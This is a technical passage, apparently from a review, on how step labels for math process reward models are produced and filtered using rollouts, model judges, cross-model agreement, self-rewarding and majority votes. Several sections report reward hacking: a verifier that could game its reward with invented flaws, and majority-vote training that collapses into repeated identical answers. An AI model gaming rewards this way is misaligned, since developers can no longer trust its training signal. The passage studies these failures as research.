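| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 12.5% | 9.4% | 12% |

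On these figures, switching to a labeller from another family helps as much as cutting the labeller's error rate from 20% to between 12% and 18%. If two labellers are equally accurate, the one from another family is the better choice. But choosing a clearly less accurate labeller for the sake of diversity will probably let through more of the generator's mistakes. The calculation is only a guide, since Kohli and *SynthAVE* measured correlation over all errors, not just false acceptances.

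Strong models tend to make similar mistakes, so a more accurate labeller may share a larger fraction of its remaining errors with the generator. This weakens the case for using a more accurate labeller but doesn't reverse it, because a labeller that accepts 10% of false claims can't produce more than 10% false agreement, even if the generator shares every one of its errors. Two models with 20% error rates and an error correlation of 0.36 would produce about the same rate of false agreement.

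The relevant error rate here is how often a model accepts wrong steps, because overall accuracy hid large differences between the Qwen completers tested on PRM800K.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, fixed claims or whole answers. Errors on reasoning steps could be more or less correlated than these results suggest. They could be less correlated because rollouts checked against an answer key have outside evidence that most of these judges lacked, and mathematics showed the least preference leakage. But Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to correlate more when one model judges another's reasoning than when both judge claims from a fixed dataset. Goel and colleagues leave the supervision of reasoning steps to future work because their measure needs a fixed set of possible answers.

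A developer can borrow Awuni and colleagues' design to measure the effect on steps. The developer gives a related and an unrelated labeller the same set of the generator's steps that people have marked as wrong, and compares how many each accepts. Each labeller's acceptance rate on other generators' wrong steps shows whether one of them is simply more lenient. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.36 led the labeller to accept 49% of the generator's errors, and a correlation of 0.26 led it to accept 41%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 600 wrong steps per labeller if the two see separate samples, and usually fewer if they see the same steps.

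## Using a model judge, and keeping only labels on which two methods agree

A judge labels a solution by reading it. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each problem with a solution split into paragraphs, and told it to check the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary. At the first error, the judge had to explain the mistake, stop and declare the solution incorrect. Every paragraph before that point counts as a correct step. The prompt did not include the correct final answer or a reference solution.

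A judge can therefore reject a flawed step that leads to the right answer, such as one that applies a claim to all numbers after proving it only for even ones. But if the judge has learned something false, such as the false cosine identity, nothing in the prompt corrects it.

The two methods also reject different correct steps, because a completer has to finish the solution while a judge only has to follow the step, which is usually easier.

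### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues trained separate PRMs on labels from rollouts, a model judge and humans, and tested them on ProcessBench. They used rollouts and the judge to label the same 860,000 samples, and took the human labels from about 264,000 samples in PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Average F1 | Errors located, GSM8K | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, GSM8K | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
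|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 62.3% | 12.1% | 91.2% | 54.4% |
| Judge | 46.5 | 44.0% | 22.3% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| People | 56.5 | 53.1% | 29.8% | 95.3% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on rollout labels was the best of the three on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH it rejected almost half of the correct solutions, as one would expect if its labels had marked many hard but valid steps as wrong. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed at least 94.8% of correct solutions on each of the four parts of ProcessBench but located no more than 44% of the errors on any of them.

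The judge can catch flaws that leave the answer intact, but training on its labels improved detection of these flaws only slightly. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on rollout labels located 22.2% of the errors, the one trained on the judge's labels 26.2%, and the one trained on human labels 38.2%. These averages are rough because they weight the seven such cases from GSM8K as heavily as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

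Training on the human labels in PRM800K gave the best results with less than a third as much data, all of it on MATH problems. PRM800K also contains different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate label quality, but its smaller size and narrower range of problems should have been a handicap.

### The agreement filter

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on that subset scored 46.3, much better than with rollouts alone but no better than with the judge alone. At this scale, the benefit of filtering was that the PRM needed less training data.

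A larger run gave a far bigger improvement. Zhang and colleagues made rollout labels for 3 million samples, and the filter cut them to 1.5 million:

| Labels used in training | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

Increasing the unfiltered data from 860,000 to 3 million samples raised F1 by only 0.1 points. More data averages out random errors, so this suggests the errors in the rollout labels followed a pattern. With filtered data, the larger run scored 20 points higher than the smaller one, although the two may also have differed in their mix of generators. Zhang and colleagues report no PRM trained on the judge's labels alone at the larger scale, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from requiring agreement and how much from using a judge.

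Filtering helped soft labels less because they still reflect the completer's weaknesses. Suppose a step is correct but difficult, and three of eight rollouts from it succeed. The judge accepts the step and its hard label is 1, so the filter keeps it. But its soft label is 0.375, which trains the PRM to give a low score to a step that both methods accepted.

Requiring more successful rollouts before a step counts as correct did not improve the unfiltered labels. F1 was 40.2 whether a step needed one success out of eight or two, then fell steadily to 36.6 with five required and 29.5 with all eight. The PRM trained with one required success already passed only 28.0% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, and a stricter threshold mislabels even more hard but valid steps as errors. A judge is a better way to make labels stricter, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the completer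 can finish the problem.

### Errors that both methods make

The generators, the completers, the judge and the base of the PRM were all Qwen models. Agreement between two Qwen models could mean that the label is right, or that both have the same blind spot. The filter can remove only errors on which the methods differ:

| Step | Rollouts | Judge | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity that changes the answer, and that the judge accepts | Reject | Accepts | Discards the solution |
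| Slip that the completer repairs and the judge notices | Accept | Rejects | Discards the solution |
| Unproved claim that leaves the answer intact, and that the judge overlooks | Accept | Accepts | Keeps a wrong label |
| Valid but unusual step that neither model can follow | Reject | Rejects | Keeps a wrong label |

For the first kind of step, the answer key gives real protection even if every model accepts the false identity. The protection is incomplete because the solution is discarded, so the PRM is not trained to reject the identity. Its scores for such steps therefore depend on what its base model has already learned.

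How much the filter helps depends on how often the false acceptances coincide. Take 1,000 wrong steps, and suppose that rollouts accept 300 of them and the judge also accepts 300. The false-agreement formula gives the overlap. The second column uses a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within families on fixed claims:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
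| Both accept, so the filter keeps a wrong label | 90 | 166 |
| Both reject, so the filter keeps a right label | 490 | 566 |
| The methods disagree, so the filter discards the step | 420 | 268 |
| Wrong labels as a share of those kept | 16% | 23% |

In both cases, the labels that the filter keeps have an error rate below the original 30%. But when the errors are correlated, the filter keeps more steps, and their labels are less reliable. A high agreement rate is therefore not evidence that the labels are good.

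Filtering also makes the errors that both methods share a larger fraction of those that remain. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 steps contain a type of gap that both methods always accept, and the methods err independently on the other 950, each at the same 30% rate. In the rollout labels, the gap accounts for 50 of 335 false acceptances, or 15%. After filtering, it accounts for 50 of about 136, or 37%. Filtering removes more than half of the wrong labels, but the PRM is still trained on every example of the shared mistake, each labeled "correct".

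### Evidence that much of the error was not shared

Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that a one-family filter does more than confirm the family's mistakes. F1 on ProcessBench, which uses human labels, rose by 26 points. If the judge had shared most of the completers' errors, the filter would have left them in place and the score would have barely changed. The filter also discarded half or more of the samples, so the two methods disagreed often.

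The PRM outperformed its judge. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, directly on ProcessBench, it scored 61.2, while their released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5. On Omni-MATH, the judge located 36.6% of the errors and the PRM located 55.2%, so the PRM can't simply have copied the judge's oversights. This may be partly because the filter removed solutions in which the judge missed an error that rollouts detected, so the PRM was never trained to approve them.

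The result is weaker for solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step, where checking the answer key doesn't help. The released PRM located 53.9% of the errors in such solutions, about twice the figure for training on the judge's labels. Some of the errors it missed may simply be hard to find, and training on the labels may have led the PRM to accept others. A developer could separate the two by running the completer and the judge on human-labelled solutions from PRM800K or ProcessBench and counting the wrong steps that both accept.

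Agreement can also help when both methods use rollouts. *Athena* (2025), a project on PRMs for problems with images, keeps only labels on which two completers agree. It reports that pairing two weak completers or two strong ones generally raised label accuracy by almost two points. Pairing a weak completer with a strong one gave the highest accuracy, 95.2%. This fits the opposite biases of the small and large Qwen completers tested on PRM800K. Two models of the same family can evidently make different mistakes if their abilities differ enough.

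### A judge that checks the rollouts

The judge can also decide which successful rollouts should count before the labels exist. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie and colleagues show the judge the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and a rollout that reached the right answer. The judge decides whether the rollout had to correct a flaw in that step. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure, and the step's hard label is 1 only if another rollout still counts as a success.

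The judge's task is easier than finding an error unaided, because the rollout has reached the answer in the key. The judge therefore sees the right answer and often a worked correction. In the earlier example, a rollout that factorises 481 as 13 × 37 contradicts the claim that 481 is prime. A PRM trained on the filtered labels gave that claim 42.6 out of 100, compared with 88.9 before filtering. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, as the judge raised label F1 for all seven completers, by 3.3 to 16.4 points.

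The filter also rejects some correct steps. If F1 measures success at finding wrong steps, as the earlier analysis of these figures suggested, the same formula shows how many labels changed in each direction:

| Completer | Judge | Wrong steps newly rejected (share of all steps) | Correct steps newly rejected (share of all steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7B | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | 13% | 6% |
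| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14B | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7B | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 14B | 6% | 2% |

The filter helps least with the small mathematics model, which already rejected many steps. With the 32B completer, the 7B judge found more of the wrong steps but also rejected many good ones. The 14B judge changed fewer labels and was right about three quarters of the time. The 7B judge has the higher F1 score here (0.680 compared with 0.634), but the 14B judge is slightly more accurate, so a developer should check both columns.

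The filter's losses on correct steps did not carry over to the finished PRM. Xie and colleagues trained on 128,000 solutions, using the 7B judge and Qwen models in every role. The filter raised average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. With it, the PRM located more errors on all four parts of the benchmark and accepted slightly more of the correct solutions.

A second stage uses the PRM's scores to revise its training labels. When a score differs from a label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label and training starts again. Three rounds, with the threshold shrinking from 0.3 to 0.1, raised F1 to 57.4. The revision can correct many labels that conflict with what the PRM has learned from the rest of the data, but a wrong label stays if the PRM's score is already close to it.

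### Which judge to use

A judge's usefulness depends mainly on how many wrong steps it finds without rejecting too many good ones. Zhang and colleagues' tests on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench show how widely this varies:

| Prompted judge | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% |
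| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The model specialised in mathematics was a worse judge than the general model of the same size and family. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, located far more errors than the others. If the Qwen team had switched to Llama, its judge would have come from another family but missed more errors. As in the comparison of shared errors, a judge from another family is the better choice only if it is nearly as accurate.

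These models are now old, but prompting a stronger one isn't necessarily the best option. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out its checks, label each step and predict whether the final answer is right. The training reward depends only on that prediction. After training on only 3,200 solutions, the model reached an F1 of 85.2, above prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus. Training needed no step labels, so errors from a separate completer or judge could not affect it.

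Developers still build PRMs within one model family. In *GPRM* (2026), Qwen3-235B inserts errors into solutions and annotates them, and the PRM starts from Qwen3-4B. The trained PRM scores 74.3 on ProcessBench.

A model from another family can audit the labels even if it doesn't supply them. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and takes its step labels from QwQ-32B. In a human audit, people agreed with 84% of the labels. A second audit used Claude Opus 4.7 and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Kappa can be low when nearly all labels are the same, so the second figure may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, an overall agreement rate would have hidden a problem in the reasoning steps, which a PRM most needs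 to judge.

Judges from the same company can behave differently. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compares four OpenAI models at locating the decisive mistake in failed agent runs. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other much more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3, and one pair tended to place the mistake earlier than the other. All four chose the same step in only 8 of 70 runs, although at least two were within one step of each other in 68. Requiring exact agreement can therefore discard many labels that differ by only one step.

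Some direct evidence suggests that agreement with other models is more useful than a model's agreement with itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled several solutions per problem, kept those whose final answer matched a target, and trained the generator on them. Accuracy on the 500-problem MATH subset rose by 4.5 points when the target was the consensus of other models, 1.5 when it was the generator's own majority answer, and 5.5 when it was the true answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment tested agreement only on final answers, so agreement on steps could behave differently.

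### Whether the judge should see the answer key

Zhang and colleagues did not give their judge the answer key, but the key still affected which of the judge's labels were kept. When a solution's final answer is wrong, rollouts from its last step nearly always end in a wrong answer too, so the rollout labels mark at least one step as wrong. If the judge marks every step correct, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. A developer who uses only a judge can get this protection without rollouts by rechecking every solution that the judge passes but whose final answer is wrong.

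Showing the judge the answer key would help it find errors. A judge that accepts the false cosine identity would see that 28 is the wrong answer and have a reason to recheck the steps. But if the judge is told that a solution's answer is right, it may accept flawed steps too easily. It would then miss the same flaws that rollouts miss, and the filter would lose much of its value. One compromise is to reveal the key only when the solution's answer is wrong, but this needs testing against human labels.

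### What to do with the discarded samples

Solutions on which the methods disagree are likely to be harder and longer than average. If two labellers have a 95% chance of agreeing on each step, independent of the other steps, they agree on every step in 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step ones.

Requiring models from different families to agree can still skew the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such a filter in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, on questions from 14 fields. Llama-3.1-70B had labelled the steps, and QwQ-32B wrote out a check of each solution. The team kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the labels, then trained a PRM to write such checks. The filter removed long solutions disproportionately, which widened the gap between training and test lengths from 0.2 to 3.1 on a standard measure. The PRM's improvement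 over majority voting tended to be smaller in fields where this gap was larger (a correlation of −0.63).

Lee and colleagues tried a looser filter and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the labels. This kept more checks, but the PRM did no better. Filtering doesn't always remove long solutions, however. With human step labels on mathematics problems, the same kind of filter brought solution lengths in the training data closer to those in the test data.

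A developer can at least compare the length, difficulty and subject of the samples before and after filtering. Some discarded solutions are partly usable. If rollouts place the first error at step 8 and the judge places it at step 5, both methods label steps 1 to 4 correct, so those steps can stay in the training data. Because all the steps recovered this way are labeled "correct", adding too many may make the PRM lenient.

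Another option is to grade labels by reliability instead of simply keeping or discarding each one. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for PRMs in biology, combines how much several weak labellers agree on a step with how consistently they judge similar steps. This preserves more of the difficult material. But a mistake that all the labellers share gets the highest agreement score, and if they also make it on similar steps, the consistency score won't expose it either.

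The samples on which the two methods disagree may also be the ones most worth labeling. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) send only uncertain solutions to a strong judge, QwQ-32B, which labels them without rollouts. Their PRM has many scoring heads on one shared network. A solution counts as uncertain if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is between 0.05 and 0.95 or the heads' scores differ by more than a small amount.

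On 100,000 solutions, this method matched the F1 from labelling everything (67.3) with half the computation. Duan and colleagues then applied it to over a million more solutions, kept about 60%, and reached an F1 of 75.0. They estimate that the labelling took 6% of the computation used to produce Zhang and colleagues' filtered data.

The generator, the judge and the base of the PRM were again all Qwen models. If the base model confidently accepts a false step, the heads will probably agree, and the step will never be sent to the stronger judge. Also sending the judge a random sample of the confident cases could catch such mistakes with little extra compute.

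## Rewards a model generates for itself

The completers and judges described so far stayed fixed while a PRM learned from their labels. A model can also supply labels or rewards for its own training, and then a mistake in one round affects what it learns in the next. How far these mistakes carry forward depends on the outside evidence used in training. Some methods check every round against an answer key, some use human labels only at the start, and some use only the model's own outputs.

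### Learning from its own search, with an answer key

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, trained one model both to write solutions and to predict whether they will reach the right answer. One of its two output layers writes the next word, and the other, the value model, scores a partial solution between −1 (heading for a wrong answer) and 1 (heading for the right one). The training data were 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, with final answers but no worked solutions.

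AlphaMath grows a tree of partial solutions instead of running separate rollouts from every step. A branch that reaches a final answer scores 1 if the answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. A branch that stops at an unfinished solution gets the value model's current prediction as its score. A step's label is the average score of all branches that passed through it. The value model then trains on these labels, the layer that writes solutions trains on solutions with right answers, and the search starts again. Chen, Liao and colleagues ran three rounds, with ten trees per question in each round.

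AlphaMath's value model trains partly on its own predictions. Suppose the search passes through a wrong step eight times. Two branches reach wrong answers and score −1 each, while six stop at unfinished solutions that the value model scores at 0.6 each. The label is the average, (−2 + 3.6)/8 = 0.2, which is mildly favourable even though every finished branch failed. If all eight branches had reached wrong answers, the label would have been −1. AlphaMath's search trees are at most eight steps deep, so branches often reach an answer and the answer key usually has a large effect on the labels.

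Checking answers against the key still doesn't reveal a flaw that leaves the answer intact. This is worse here than with ordinary rollout labels because the generator learns to imitate solutions with right answers, so such a flaw can become more common with each round.

PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, derives step rewards from final-answer labels without any search. Its PRM is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for step $s_t$ depends on how much more probable the step has become under the PRM:

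$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(s_t\mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}.$$

Training the process reward model (PRM) adjusts only the sum of its rewards, which should be high if the final answer matches the answer key and low if it doesn't. During reinforcement learning, the PRM keeps training on the generator's latest solutions, each checked against the key.

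The answer key constrains the sum of the step rewards but not how it divides among the steps. If a three-step solution with a wrong answer should total −3, the rewards (0, 0, −3) and (−3, 0, 0) fit equally well. The PRM can learn which step caused the error only from other solutions that contain some of the same steps. Xie and colleagues list results for two EurusPRM models from this line of work. Their average ProcessBench F1 scores were 31.2 and 31.3, and they passed only 18% to 44% of the correct solutions, depending on the part of the benchmark. In best-of-8 selection they reached 74.2% and 74.6%, below the 75.8% of a plain majority vote.

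### A PRM that rewrites its own labels

Iterative relabelling, the second stage of Xie and colleagues' method, uses the key once and then relies on the PRM. If $r_t$ is the PRM's score for a step in its own training data and $y_t$ the current label, the new label is

$$y_t' = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t-y_t| > \delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a set threshold. Along with the rise in average ProcessBench F1 from 44.3 to 57.4, the share of errors located rose from 55.6% to 65.5% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 32.9% on Omni-MATH. The benefit for selection was smaller, with best-of-8 accuracy going from 74.7% to 75.9%, about level with the majority vote.

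Xie and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that few wrong labels remain after their judge has filtered the rollouts, so a large disagreement more likely means a wrong label than a wrong score. However, with the same completer and judge, only 69.3% of the filtered labels matched human ones on PRM800K solutions. What the rule needs is a PRM that is more accurate than its labels. If labels are wrong at rate $a$ and the PRM's verdicts at rate $b$, and the two err independently, the chance that the label is the wrong one when they disagree is

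$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)}.$$

This is above one half only if $a > b$. With $a = 30\%$ and $b = 20\%$, it is 63%.

A PRM can become more accurate than its labels because it averages over many similar steps. But it averages over the errors too, so the outcome depends on how often the labels are wrong for a particular kind of step. Take 100 uses of the false cosine identity, and suppose the PRM can't tell them apart, so that it gives each one the average of their labels. With a threshold of 0.3, one round has these effects:

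| Uses labelled "correct" | PRM's score | Labels that the rule replaces | Average label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 0.30 | The 30 wrong ones | 0.09 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | The 20 right ones | 0.96 |

The rule removes most of the error in the first case, but in the second it overwrites the only correct labels and makes the next PRM even more confident in the false identity. The rise in F1, measured against human labels, suggests that the first case was more common in Xie and colleagues' data. The second could still have occurred for particular kinds of mistake, and the later rounds wouldn't reveal it because the key isn't used again.

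### Graders that start from human judgements

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from its own scores. The original method worked for following instructions but could make a model worse at mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to individual steps of a solution. At each step, the model writes six candidates and compares them in pairs, without using an answer key. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the next step, and the best and worst candidates form a training pair.

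The model's initial ability to judge steps did come from outside, however. The team trained a Qwen2.5-72B PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, used it to pick better and worse steps, and kept the pairs on which OpenAI's o1 agreed. About 4,200 such comparisons, with o1's explanations, taught the model to judge before self-rewarding began. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks then changed as follows:

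| Model and method | Before self-rewarding | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, judging steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B, judging whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B, judging steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B, judging whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Judging steps worked better, but the 72B model's gain is less reliable than it looks, because about four fifths of it comes from eight more right answers on two small benchmarks of 30 and 40 problems. On MATH, the 72B model improved only from 75.6% to 76.6%, while the 7B model improved from 69.5% to 73.3%.

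The models did not become better judges. The 72B model was right on 95.6% of 500 held-out comparisons both before and after the three rounds. Those comparisons came from the same PRM and o1, so the test measures how well the model reproduces the judgements it started with. Its solutions also went from 8.4 steps to 5.5 on MATH, while the average step became more than 50% longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues link these changes partly to the model's preferences as a judge.

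Without special training, models gain little from grading themselves. Lu and colleagues found this on all nine of their benchmarks. One reason may be that a judge prefers its own text. On questions of fact, another reason is that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it.

Self-grading works better where checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The accuracy of a Qwen3-1.7B model rewarded by its own verdicts rose from just above 60% to over 80%. Most steps in a hard mathematical argument are harder to check than answers to these puzzles.

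### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its second check

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so grading it requires reading it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier, a model that lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems, and the verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ the mathematician's.

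A verifier can exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that don't exist. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those scores to check whether the reported flaws are real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so the improvement may partly reflect the verifier learning which analyses the meta-verifier scores highly.

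The verifier then supplied the reward for a generator. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the generator tended to rate its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the generator's assessment of it. If the verifier scores a proof 0, a generator that also scores it 0 and gives a sound analysis receives 0.24, while one that scores it as perfect receives nothing.

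As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for new and harder proofs. Mathematicians first labelled these with help from the verifier's analyses, but in the last two rounds of training an automatic procedure did all the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the proof its lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof gets a score of 1. The procedure sets the remaining proofs aside.

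Repeating the analysis catches flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that type of flaw, all 64 miss it and the proof gets a full score. The verifier then trains on that label, and the generator starts from the verifier's parameters, so the failure can persist in both models.

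Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Some of their results are based on the verifier's own scores, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but mathematicians graded the main competition results. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. This is good evidence that two rounds of automatic labelling did not seriously harm the system, though human labels had shaped both checkers beforehand.

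### Majority vote in place of the answer key

A model can also produce the reference answers used to grade its own solutions. In majority-vote training, it answers each problem several times. Solutions that end in the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

A developer who labels steps using the model's majority-vote answers loses the protection that a real answer key gives. Suppose the model's most common answer to the cosine problem is 28. Rollouts from the false third step then match the voted answer, so that step counts as correct, while rollouts from the sound second step that reach the true answer, 152, count as failures.

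He and colleagues derive what this reward does to a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{k\,p}{k\,p+1-p}, \qquad k = e^{1/\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $k$, whether or not that answer is right. The other answers become less likely but keep their proportions to one another. In practice, a single training update makes only part of this change.

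Consider two problems. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. On problem B, it is right 55% of the time. With $k = 2$ and enough samples for the most common answer to win every vote:

| Round | A: right answer | A: common wrong answer | B: right answer | Average accuracy | Average reward |
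|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 55% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 62% | 71% | 49.3% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 83% | 50.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 87% | 91% | 50.2% | 89% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 98% | 50.1% | 97% |

Average accuracy rises slightly while the right answer to A nearly disappears. The reward rises to 97%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training had gone very well. A real vote is noisier, so the right answer to A still wins about 40% of the time with 16 samples, but only about 20% with 256. Extra samples identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that the probability of the most likely answer to a problem approaches 1 even if that answer is wrong.

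### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The calculation treats each problem alone, but a model trains on many problems at once, and they all change the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

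Problem A can therefore move the right way if the other problems in its batch teach something useful for it. This works as long as the errors from different problems have little in common and cancel out. As batches grow, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from a true key, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with a wrong vote, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its correct update, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors and the correct updates each point in a common direction. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is 0 and the misdirection vanishes, however many votes are wrong. If the errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct updates, wrong votes on 30% of problems leave a misdirected part 30% as large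 as the correct update.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards from a real key in two ways, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column gives the estimated cosine between each reward's average update and the key's, where 1 means the same direction (estimates can slightly exceed 1):

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Alignment with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
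| Key, flipped according to response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Key, flipped according to response length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random errors left the direction unchanged, but the same number of errors with a common pattern ruined it. A PRM's training labels raise the same concern. If a model misapplies the cosine identity in one problem, the rest of the batch will probably outweigh the error, but the errors add up if it does so throughout a set of trigonometry problems.

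Voted rewards matched the answer key for single updates but not over whole training runs. After 20 steps, majority accuracy on the 500-problem MATH subset rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted rewards and to 84.5% with the answer key. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. The runs used only one model and were too short to show what happens after hundreds of steps.

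### Early gains and later collapse

Training on majority-vote rewards can collapse in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these rewards with 32 samples per problem. With two sets of training problems, the model's peak accuracy on other tests essentially matched that of training with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast as it did with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with the true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

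The collapse came with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had begun writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximises the reward, since identical answers always agree. It is also an extreme case of errors sharing a common direction, because every problem pushes the model towards the same behaviour.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a more detailed example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. The model correctly calculated that preparing a sugar solution required 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it also reached the right result in its reasoning and then answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward. A PRM that scored only the reasoning steps might also have approved them.

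He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on self-generated rewards under varied settings and found that nearly all of them eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The amount of data mattered more than the settings. Training stayed stable for all 600 steps with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Small sets probably let the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing its general behaviour. In one run, the majority answers were wrong for almost all of the 32 training problems, but the model still improved on other benchmarks.

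Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stopping early, with 1% of the problems held out along with their true answers to show when accuracy peaks.
- Taking the votes once from the original model and keeping them fixed, which stabilised training and gave about the same accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse and reached accuracy comparable to training with the key on the full set.

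The first brings back a little outside evidence. Fixed votes stop the model from changing its answers to increase agreement, but every wrong vote stays in the data. Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed votes because they found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the update that the answer key would give. The easiest third of problems can be found without a key by choosing those on which the model's answers agree most. This may remove problems like A, but it keeps any on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

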